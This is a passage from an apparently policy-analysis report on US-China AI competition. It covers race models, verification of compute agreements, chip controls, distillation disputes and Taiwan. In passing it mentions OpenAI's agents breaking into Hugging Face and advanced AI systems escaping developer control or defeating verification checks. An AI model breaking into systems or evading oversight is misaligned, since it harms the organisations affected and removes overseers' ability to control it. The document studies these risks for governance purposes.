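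| What the teams know | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | e = 1, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 78% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams have no idea where they stand, because they don't know whether cutting corners would help. Governments can hardly arrange this, though in 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to it, because teams knew their resources but not which approach would work. Going from the second row to the third lowers the risk in the left-hand column but raises it in the right-hand one, so the paper's conclusion that more information raises the danger is too simple.

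A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when the other is weak too. When both teams' capabilities are public, any close race is dangerous, however capable the teams are. Extra competitors make close races more likely. When everyone's capability is known (the left-hand column), going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67 to 83 per cent.

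Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the race, so the state with the higher score is likely, but not certain, to win. Its probability of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where the lead is the difference between the two states' scores and m is the *decisiveness* of the race, meaning how reliably better performance brings victory. If one state's score is 0.2 higher, it has a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88 per cent chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety returns to D/e.

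When luck matters a lot, cutting safety only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so states mostly keep their precautions. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to cut safety. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer once decisiveness rises above about 6. Above that level, a small advantage is worth so much that two states cut safety drastically if they learn they are close.

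Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both dangers with events of the late 1950s. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with about 40 of its own. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Better information might have prevented much of this buildup.

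But in the space race, accurate information had the opposite effect. President Eisenhower gave low priority to launching an American satellite quickly until October 1957, when Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The Americans then hurried, failing with a launch in December and succeeding in January.

These cases fit the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. In the missile case, a state also built more weapons than it needed, which isn't the same as building them carelessly.

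Their account of the atomic bomb may be more useful for AI. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the American and British governments expected success, and the race had become much more decisive. If AI follows this pattern, openness about capabilities is safest early on and gets riskier as the race nears its end. This is a reason to agree on disclosure soon, although nobody knows how to measure decisiveness for AI.

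An important gap in this argument is that the states in these models choose once and can't make agreements. If they could, each could make its restraint conditional on what it saw the other doing, which would give information a second use. More recent work includes this possibility. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. In the high-risk case, hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) treats the same problem as one of delay, in which rivals can see a new capability only some time after its developer has it.

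Knowing about a rival's progress can lead states to race if they have no agreement, but it can also help them maintain an agreement once they have one.

### Can safer technology make a race more dangerous?

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. In this model, making the riskiest technologies safer can sometimes increase the overall danger, because states may start using systems they had been avoiding.

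A small example, much simpler than their model, shows how. Suppose a state can deploy a cautious system with a 5 per cent chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 30 per cent chance. If there is no disaster, the cautious system wins the race half the time and the powerful one wins three-quarters of the time. The rival wins the rest of the time, without causing a disaster. The state values its own win at 1 and a disaster at 0. With enmity at 0.6, it values a rival's win at 0.4. The cautious system is then worth 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.67, and the powerful one is worth 0.7 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4), or about 0.60, so the state chooses the cautious system.

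Now researchers reduce the powerful system's risk from 30 to 20 per cent. Its value rises to 0.68, and the state switches to it. The safety improvement has raised the chance of disaster from 5 to 20 per cent.

With enmity at 1, however, the state would use the powerful system even at the original risk, because that system is worth 0.53 and the cautious one 0.48. The research therefore cuts the chance of disaster from 30 to 20 per cent. Partial improvements are most likely to backfire between moderately hostile rivals, who would otherwise have used the cautious system. An improvement that brought the powerful system's risk below 5 per cent would help at either level of enmity. The American and Chinese governments might still reasonably share safety research, but they would need to watch whether it led either of them to deploy riskier systems.

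A bigger lead is always safer under the D/e formula, but not in Stafford and colleagues' model, where a follower can gain knowledge over time and has some chance of winning even with less advanced technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is too weak to have much chance, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

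*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support for worrying about followers. People played a two-player race in which unsafe steps paid more and moved them forward faster, but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. In this game, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A government might be more careful about a disaster that would hit its own population, or less careful because part of the damage would fall on other countries.

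Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled that last possibility by letting the loser's carelessness add to the danger as well as the winner's. Each state then bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own choices, and takes less care. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 1, and both contribute equally to the danger, the safety each state chooses can fall by half under their formula. This version seems closer to real AI than a race in which only the winner's system can do harm, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when OpenAI hadn't won any race.

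### What would winning be worth?

Models that start from a trade-off between safety and speed assume that both sides want to win. People who disagree about whether the United States should race often disagree about that assumption.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. On this view, each state values racing alone at 4, both holding back at 3, both racing at 2 and holding back alone at 0, so racing is better for it whatever the other state does.

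Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this ordering. They argue that racing isn't in any state's interest, including the likely winner's, although it may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race. If each state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, but would rather join a race than be the only one to hold back, the game is a stag hunt. They cite related criticisms by Katzke and Futerman, whose *The Manhattan Trap* also argues against racing.

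Which of the two games applies depends largely on how likely the rivals think the winner is to lose control of its AI, and how much power they think it would have if it kept control. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3, losing control is worth 0, and winning with the AI under control is worth V. If q is the probability of losing control, racing alone has an expected value of (1 − q)V, which is better than mutual restraint only if q is below 1 − 3/V.

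| Value of winning with control (V) | Racing alone beats mutual restraint if q is below |
|---|---|
| 4 (a useful advantage) | 25% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 (lasting dominance) | 70% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use only the order of their payoffs, so the percentages are illustrative. A government that expects lasting dominance could prefer to race despite a very high risk of losing control, while one that expects a modest and temporary advantage would need to be fairly confident of keeping control.

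*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds much the same division among experts. People who hold what it calls the dominance doctrine expect the first state with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to gain overwhelming power over the rest, which implies a very large V and a small q. People who hold the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop, but expect humans to lose control of it, which would make q so high that V hardly matters. A third group expects AI to replace a lot of human work without overturning the balance of power, which implies a smaller V.

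Two governments facing the same technology could therefore be playing different games. Evidence about q, some of which might come from joint testing, could change which game each is playing. If both governments saw advanced systems repeatedly escape control, racing alone would look less attractive, even to officials who neither trusted nor liked the other side. Reassuring evidence could make it look more attractive. With V at 5, lowering q from 50 to 30 per cent raises the value of racing alone from 2.5 to 3.5, which turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

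### The case for keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential argument for racing in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He takes the danger of losing control seriously, but thinks a comfortable American lead is the best protection against it, because the US could then use some of that lead to stop and fix safety problems without a rival overtaking it.

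He expects AI to speed up AI research so much that a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of AI if China accepted limits on the spread of the technology and common safety rules. China would accept because it would know it could not win.

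The D/e formula partly supports Aschenbrenner. With enmity at 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the risk of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. But measures that widen a lead, such as restrictions on chip exports, may also make the rival more hostile. If the lead rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk stays at 60 per cent. Aschenbrenner writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", which suggests he thinks losing would be almost as bad as a disaster. That view would put American enmity close to 1.

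He may also be counting on the wrong kind of lead. Chris McGuire describes America as ahead but China as close enough to believe it can catch up, which sounds a lot like the capable follower that worries Stafford and colleagues. A lead might be safe if it were large enough to make China give up, but a smaller one, combined with high enmity, could make China gamble.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that leads in AI last long enough to be useful. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and argues that giving up safeguards for such a brief advantage makes no sense. Aschenbrenner could reply that during a sudden acceleration even a small lead would grow too quickly for anyone to close it by copying. Abiri's figures, which date from 2025 or earlier, can't settle this because they describe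 ordinary progress and no such acceleration has happened.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another argument for racing, though they reject the overall case for it. Researchers may need very capable systems, both to study and to use as assistants, in order to learn how to control such systems. If so, slowing AI down would slow safety research too. This is plausible for some research, but the research only helps if the leader pauses to use what it has learned, which is difficult with a rival just behind.

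Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) identify three dangers in trying to win the AI race. The United States might lose. The race might lead to war, because rapid progress makes the balance of power hard to judge and tempts states to automate nuclear decisions. Or humans might lose control of the AI, so that neither country wins. They want the United States to put safety first, through its own measures and joint ones, and to avoid provoking China into a race it doesn't yet seem determined to win.

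The possibility of war is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner's deal. He hopes that an early offer would avoid desperate attempts to sabotage Western AI. But the United States would be making the offer when it was about to be able to do whatever it liked, and China would have to believe that it would keep its promise afterwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war especially plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. The plan can reassure someone who trusts American promises, but a Chinese official who doubts them has a reason to act before the American lead becomes decisive.

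A leader could instead share some of its discoveries earlier. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager analyse a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides do better by keeping the pact than by breaking it, so neither has to rely on the other's goodwill. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a rough precedent, since it gives countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology.

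### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rival states could deter each other from bidding for AI dominance, even without trust, by threatening sabotage. Amadori and colleagues quote their warning that a country that had superintelligence to itself could overpower others as the Conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also mentions that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has outlined how threats of sabotage might support cooperation between the United States and China.

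The prisoner's dilemma from the earlier examples shows how this could work. Racing alone was worth 5 and mutual restraint 4. Suppose the other state will try to sabotage a lone racer, and a successful attack leaves the racer with 1. If the attack succeeds with probability k, racing alone is worth 5(1 − k) + k on average, or 5 − 4k, which is less than 4 whenever k is above 1/4. Each state then has reason to hold back if it believes the other could and would do enough damage, even if it has no confidence in the other's intentions.

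The outcome then depends on whether the threat is believable. An attacker has to know that its rival is making a bid for dominance, and Rendall and colleagues stress that AI capabilities are hard to count or measure. If a developer can keep a new system to itself for months, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes, the attack may come too late. A state that expects sabotage also has good reason to hide its data centres and protect them better, which lowers k and makes its rival less sure of what the state is doing.

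The attacker must also be willing to risk retaliation. Damaging a nuclear power's most valuable research could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, but allow for "carefully crafted deterrence measures" alongside cooperation. Such measures would have to specify which activities would provoke an attack and how far it would go. If the threat were vague, a nervous government might attack an ordinary training run, or an ambitious one might assume that nobody would respond.

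Even with a clear threat, it would be hard to work out why a project had failed. Large AI projects can fail because of bugs, faulty chips or the AI's own behaviour. If a Chinese training run collapsed during a tense week, Beijing would have to decide whether American sabotage was to blame. An American denial over the new incident channel would do little to help, because Beijing would expect one whether or not the US was responsible.

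## What practical obstacles stand in the way of an agreement?

Almost any agreement that goes beyond a hotline is hard to reach because compliance is difficult to check. Beijing, for example, would have more reason to believe an American denial of sabotage if Chinese inspectors could verify it. Other obstacles would remain even if checking were perfect. China expects to close the American lead, the two governments are fighting over chips and copied models, Beijing links unrelated talks to Taiwan, and it isn't clear which offices would run an agreement. Only some of these obstacles would disappear if the United States and China got on as well as the United States and Canada usually do.

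### What would inspectors learn?

States rarely agree to limit their arms, although arming is expensive for everyone. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) attributes this to the need for monitoring. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security. Inspections may also reveal other weapons or targets, according to *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the Belfer Center's account of a seminar by Vaynman.

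In the 1990s, Iraq complained that United Nations weapons inspectors were spying on it. Iraq had broken the rules for years, but in January 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma can show when this trade-off prevents an agreement. Mutual restraint was worth 4, racing alone 5, and a mutual race 2. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and the other side then races too, leaving the cheat with 2. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − d) + 2d = 5 − 3d on average, which is less than 4 if d is above 1/3.

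Inspection also exposes some of each side's secrets. Suppose the resulting loss is kd, which grows as inspection becomes more thorough. An inspection just good enough to deter cheating then causes a loss of k/3, so the agreement is worth 4 − k/3 to each side, which is better than a mutual race only if k is below 6. At k = 3 the agreement is worth 3, and both sides would sign. At k = 9 it is worth 1, and both would rather race, even though inspection would deter cheating. Better inspection methods lower k, and so does a friendlier relationship, because a leaked secret does less harm if the other side would never use it.

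For AI, k could be very high. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, often many billions of them. Anyone who copies them can run the model or remove its safeguards without repeating the training. An inspector with access to the weights might be able to take the model, which isn't a risk when inspectors count missiles.

Inspecting a training run could expose other secrets. To confirm that a company had left dangerous biology out of a model's training data, an inspector would want to see the data, and probably the code and logs too. These would reveal techniques that let one laboratory get more out of its chips than another. Data centres are easier to inspect, since a visitor can count machines and read the electricity meter, but the visitor also learns how the site gets its power and how well guarded it is. That information would help a government plan the kind of sabotage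 that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss.

Some past arms inspections revealed little beyond the answer to one question. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable test for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. The lack of such a test is a serious problem for an agreement about dangerous behaviour, but it matters less for a cap on computing power, because chips use electricity and give off heat whatever they are computing.

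### What can anyone check today?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what its owner claims, and that nobody is doing large-scale work in secret. Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which could eventually verify compliance on its own:

| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
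|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers the other side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Trusted computers rerun some declared work, and meters show whether it accounts for the total | Unsolved technical problems |
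| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Hard to prove findings to anyone else |

Under the sensor method, a company might declare that its data centre spent March running a chatbot for customers. It would send an encrypted record of the work to a small group of computers secured by both governments, which would rerun random pieces of the work and check that the results match. Power readings would show roughly how much computing the centre did in total, and if the chatbot accounted for only 60 per cent of it, inspectors would ask about the rest. Nobody from the other country would need to see the weights. But a cheat could design code or data to fool the rerun, and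 researchers don't yet have reliable ways to detect this.

Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the first three methods until research advances substantially. The other three could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, though an engineer in either country would need a lot of courage to report a secret government project to foreigners.

More recent assessments are similar. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also rates the most demanding audits, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, as not yet feasible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of what a known group of AI chips has been doing, without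 requiring a processor that both sides trust. The method does not cover undeclared chips.

The practical obstacles may be the hardest to overcome. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers an agreement that would require monitoring every facility with enough chips to break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control known facilities, by cutting the power if necessary. Tracking new chips also looks possible because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need.

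Finding existing chips is much harder. Satellites can reliably spot data centres using more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group, has located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without identifying a company, and those chips could fill about a hundred sites of 10,000 each.

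A forbidden training run that needs 100,000 chips in one place would be difficult to hide, but satellites may not help much if better methods let a developer do the same with 5,000. Limits on computing power also leave developers free to improve their algorithms and data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking limits on research itself, and notes that experts who can advance the frontier are currently rare. That helps inspectors, who have fewer people to interview, but AI may soon automate much of the experts' research.

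*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for rogue data centres, and lists methods that researchers need to start work on early. It warns that it may be very difficult to design checks that a highly capable AI couldn't defeat. The two governments could probably start checking the largest declared data centres fairly soon, using visits, interviews and electricity records. Detecting a medium-sized project that a state is determined to hide will probably take years more work.

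Finding small data centres would be less urgent if the United States and China were friendly, though no easier. For example, the United States has no treaty for counting British nuclear warheads. Friendly countries do still accept some checks, and international nuclear inspectors visit sites in Canada and Japan. Companies would also still want to protect their model weights from competitors and criminals.

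According to Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Western governments often expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, while China's government tends to want trust first. If so, Washington might offer inspections as a first step when Beijing sees them as one of the last. But China's preference may have less to do with culture than with being behind, since a weaker state often has more to lose if its rival learns from inspections exactly how weak it is.

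### Why does it matter that China may catch up?

Inspectors can find out what a state is doing now, but not what it will do when it is stronger. James Fearon described this **commitment problem** in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states may each know exactly how strong the other is and prefer a deal to war, but still fight if one of them is rising. The rising state can promise to keep to today's terms, but later it will be able to demand better ones, and no court can hold it to its promise. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it is still ahead.

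The same reasoning applies to limits on AI. Suppose the benefits of AI are worth 100 in each of two periods, and America's lead gets it 60 of them. A race costs each country 4 per period but preserves the lead. Under a limit, neither pays these costs, but China catches up by the second period and can demand half:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 56 + 56 = 112 | 36 + 36 = 72 |
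| Limit, and China then demands half | 60 + 50 = 110 | 40 + 50 = 90 |
| Limit, and China keeps to the original split | 60 + 60 = 120 | 40 + 40 = 80 |

Both countries prefer the outcome in the bottom row to a race. China could promise to accept the 40 it would get there, but after catching up it could get 50 and would have no reason to keep the promise. The United States therefore rejects the limit.

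An early concession from China could solve this. If it were worth 3 in the first period, the United States would get 113 and China 87, so both would do better than by racing. But if China catching up left the United States with only 10 in the second period, the limit would be worth 70 to the United States, 42 less than racing. China has only 40 to give in the first period, so no concession would be large enough. An official who expects superintelligence to give one country overwhelming power might see the choice this way.

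China has the opposite worry. A limit that froze both countries where they are would leave China permanently second. If the American lead kept growing, China would have to rely on American promises not to exploit that lead. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal had the same weakness.

Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far Chinese models trail American ones. It used an index that combines many tests, and counted the months between an American model first reaching a given level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. Since 2023, the gap had averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. The estimate leaves out unreleased models and is now most of a year old.

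The gap in chips may be larger. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s as they tried to develop their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He was defending American policy at the time, so his estimate isn't neutral. But if both estimates are roughly right, Chinese officials have some reason to expect to catch up in models, and American officials have some reason to expect their lead in chips to grow. Either government might therefore want to wait for better terms.

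Two countries can have a commitment problem without hating each other, as long as they disagree over terms and nobody can enforce their promises. But countries worry much less about a rising power when they don't expect it to use its strength against them. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war, although fear of Germany may have mattered as much as friendship.

### The fight over chips

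The United States is trying to preserve its lead partly by restricting China's access to chips. On 16 November 2026, as Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the restrictions by using data centres in other countries, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide companies based in China or about 20 other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's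 remote access to advanced SI chips*. Shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

China has a lot to lose from the new US chip restrictions. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions went against the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China could also restrict mineral exports again, as its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium,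 germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that America's chip policy has blocked progress towards an international safety regime, which would need the Chinese government and companies to take part. The Shenzhen meeting is some evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because Xi received Trump warmly despite the new rule, and the Chinese account said both sides had pledged to cooperate more on AI. But such a pledge commits them to much less than a limit on training would.

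Chip controls could do more damage to a verified limit. Such a limit would probably begin with each country declaring its chips, and Chinese companies could hardly declare smuggled ones without exposing their suppliers. The new rule may also push Chinese developers towards domestic chips. Shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 9 per cent after the announcement. Koopmanschap and Barten's tracking plan depends on a few companies making nearly all the important chips, so if China makes more of its own, inspectors will need access to Chinese factories.

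The controls could also help, because an agreement would need records similar to those they now require. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies now have to identify their end users. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. Washington could then offer China chips in return for accepting inspections.

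The United States would lose most of its reason for the controls if it stopped regarding China as an enemy. But domestic politics also affected the latest rule. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, attributed the rule to the controversy over Jensen Huang. Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China.

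### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

Developers can also catch up by learning from a rival's model. In *distillation*, they ask a powerful model many questions and train another model on its answers. The method is common and often legal, but American companies restrict its use by competitors.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes companies sharing premium subscriptions and using proxies to get around geographical restrictions. China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and said that American companies distil models too, according to *China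 dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported that Reuters had reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from research into industry, with official encouragement. The review doesn't show that Beijing knew about covert campaigns. Newer claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot copied OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rely largely on anonymous sources and statements by American AI providers, and public technical records don't confirm them, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026).

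American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Bessent threatened sanctions the same month.

This dispute could make joint safety testing difficult, because testing a model looks much like distilling it. In both cases, outsiders ask many hard questions and keep the answers. The model's written reasoning is especially useful to safety testers, but it is also valuable to someone trying to copy the model. OpenAI said in September that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and had found related activity by more than 15,000 users. If companies respond by hiding more of the reasoning, foreign safety testers will see less of it too.

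Some of this conflict would exist even between allied countries. OpenAI generally forbids customers in any country from using its models' outputs to build competing products. But if a Canadian company broke that rule, the dispute would probably go to lawyers, and the FBI would be less likely to describe it as a threat to American technological leadership.

### What does Taiwan have to do with AI safety?

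Governments sometimes tie progress on one issue to another, which political scientists call *issue linkage*. In July 2024, two months after the AI talks in Geneva, China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. The nuclear talks had restarted only the previous November.

A government can protest by suspending talks, and an AI dialogue that produces little is especially easy to give up. Suppose Beijing values the talks at 1 and preventing an arms sale at 20. Suspending them is worthwhile if it has more than a 5 per cent chance of preventing the sale. If Beijing valued the talks at 10, the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent.

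A dispute over Taiwan could have prevented the September summit at which the two countries agreed to the AI dialogue. Beijing is believed to have threatened to cancel the summit if Washington approved a $14 billion arms package for the island, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). Trump said in May that the package could be a bargaining chip with China (NDTV, *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*), and it was still awaiting approval after Shenzhen.

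Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute expects no announcement of arms sales to Taiwan for at least a month, and perhaps not until after the Miami summit, according to Fakti.bg's *Expert: No breakthrough on Taiwan issue after Trump–Xi meeting*. But such delays aren't always concessions to Beijing. Boston 25 News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* suggests that limited manufacturing capacity may matter more, particularly for future sales.

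Taiwan also matters to AI agreements directly, because a system for tracking new chips would need TSMC's cooperation, and probably the Taiwanese government's. Beijing would be unlikely to sign an agreement that gave that government an official role. Triolo worries that if Beijing thought American companies were using Taiwanese-made chips to get close to AGI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider.

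This obstacle is hard to separate from hostility, since Taiwan is one of the main reasons for it. China would presumably still claim the island even if it were on good terms with Washington. But the United States might sell Taiwan fewer weapons if it didn't fear an invasion, and Beijing would then have less to protest about.

### Who would run an agreement?

The US body for testing advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, but Bessent runs much of the diplomacy from the Treasury. The Treasury and the National Security Council also wrote the new chip rule that Commerce issued. Bessent has criticised Commerce for being slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. A Chinese official with an urgent technical question might not know which department to call.

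Responsibility is divided in China too. The foreign ministry led the delegation to Geneva, Vice-Premier He Lifeng has negotiated with Bessent, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services. China presented an AI safety institute at a summit in Paris in February 2025, but Triolo describes it as a network of organisations, so it may not have the authority to act for the government. In mid-November, people familiar with the discussions said that communication about AI incidents still relied largely on direct contacts between senior officials, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*. This may work when the officials know each other, but it may work less well if an incident happens at night or after one of them has lost his job.

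The officials also need to find out about incidents. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, normally within 15 days. A report sent to a state office two weeks after an incident is not much help to federal officials trying to reassure Beijing. A federal law could require faster reporting, but Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails.

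China has more power to demand information quickly. Since November 2025, its rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours. The rules may not cover an AI system that evades its developer's controls without damaging a network, and they do not require Chinese officials to tell the United States.

None of these problems depends much on enmity. American and Canadian officials would also have to decide who answers the phone.

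### Do the talks help China play for time?

Some American sceptics fear that China will use talks to delay tougher measures while it catches up. Some evidence supports this worry, besides China's complaints at Geneva about American restrictions. In November 2026, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed export restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat. The Commerce Department promised in early 2025 to replace a Biden-era rule on chip exports, but it didn't act until November 2026. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies, The Korea Times reported.

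The trade truce explains the delay better than the AI talks, which had barely begun. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China supplied critical minerals.

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue AI talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chris McGuire, who expects little from the relationship, also thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the dangers. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two countries to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

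China would also learn something about the United States, but these conversations don't require either country to show the other its weights or code, and a delegation can decline to answer any question. The United States would give up much more if it postponed chip controls to keep the talks going. Washington showed that it was willing to put the talks at risk when it issued the new rule three days before Trump met Xi.

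## How could having an enemy be part of a state's identity?

The models of arms races and AI races do not explain where hostility comes from. State identity is one possible source. If Americans partly understand their country as the opponent of communist China, or Chinese people see theirs as a nation that America is trying to hold down, then ending the rivalry would take away part of that identity, even if it made both countries safer.

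Political theorists have made at least four different claims about how having an enemy could be part of a state's identity, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

### Four claims about enemies

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, made the most sweeping claim. In *The Concept of the Political*, first published in 1927, he argued that a political community exists only where a group distinguishes its friends from its enemies. By an enemy he meant another group that the community might, in an extreme case, have to fight. The enemy doesn't have to be wicked and may even be a good trading partner, so the United States and China could be enemies in his sense even though China agreed in May to buy Boeing aircraft. On this view the two countries could stop being enemies, but each would have to find another enemy or cease to be a political community.

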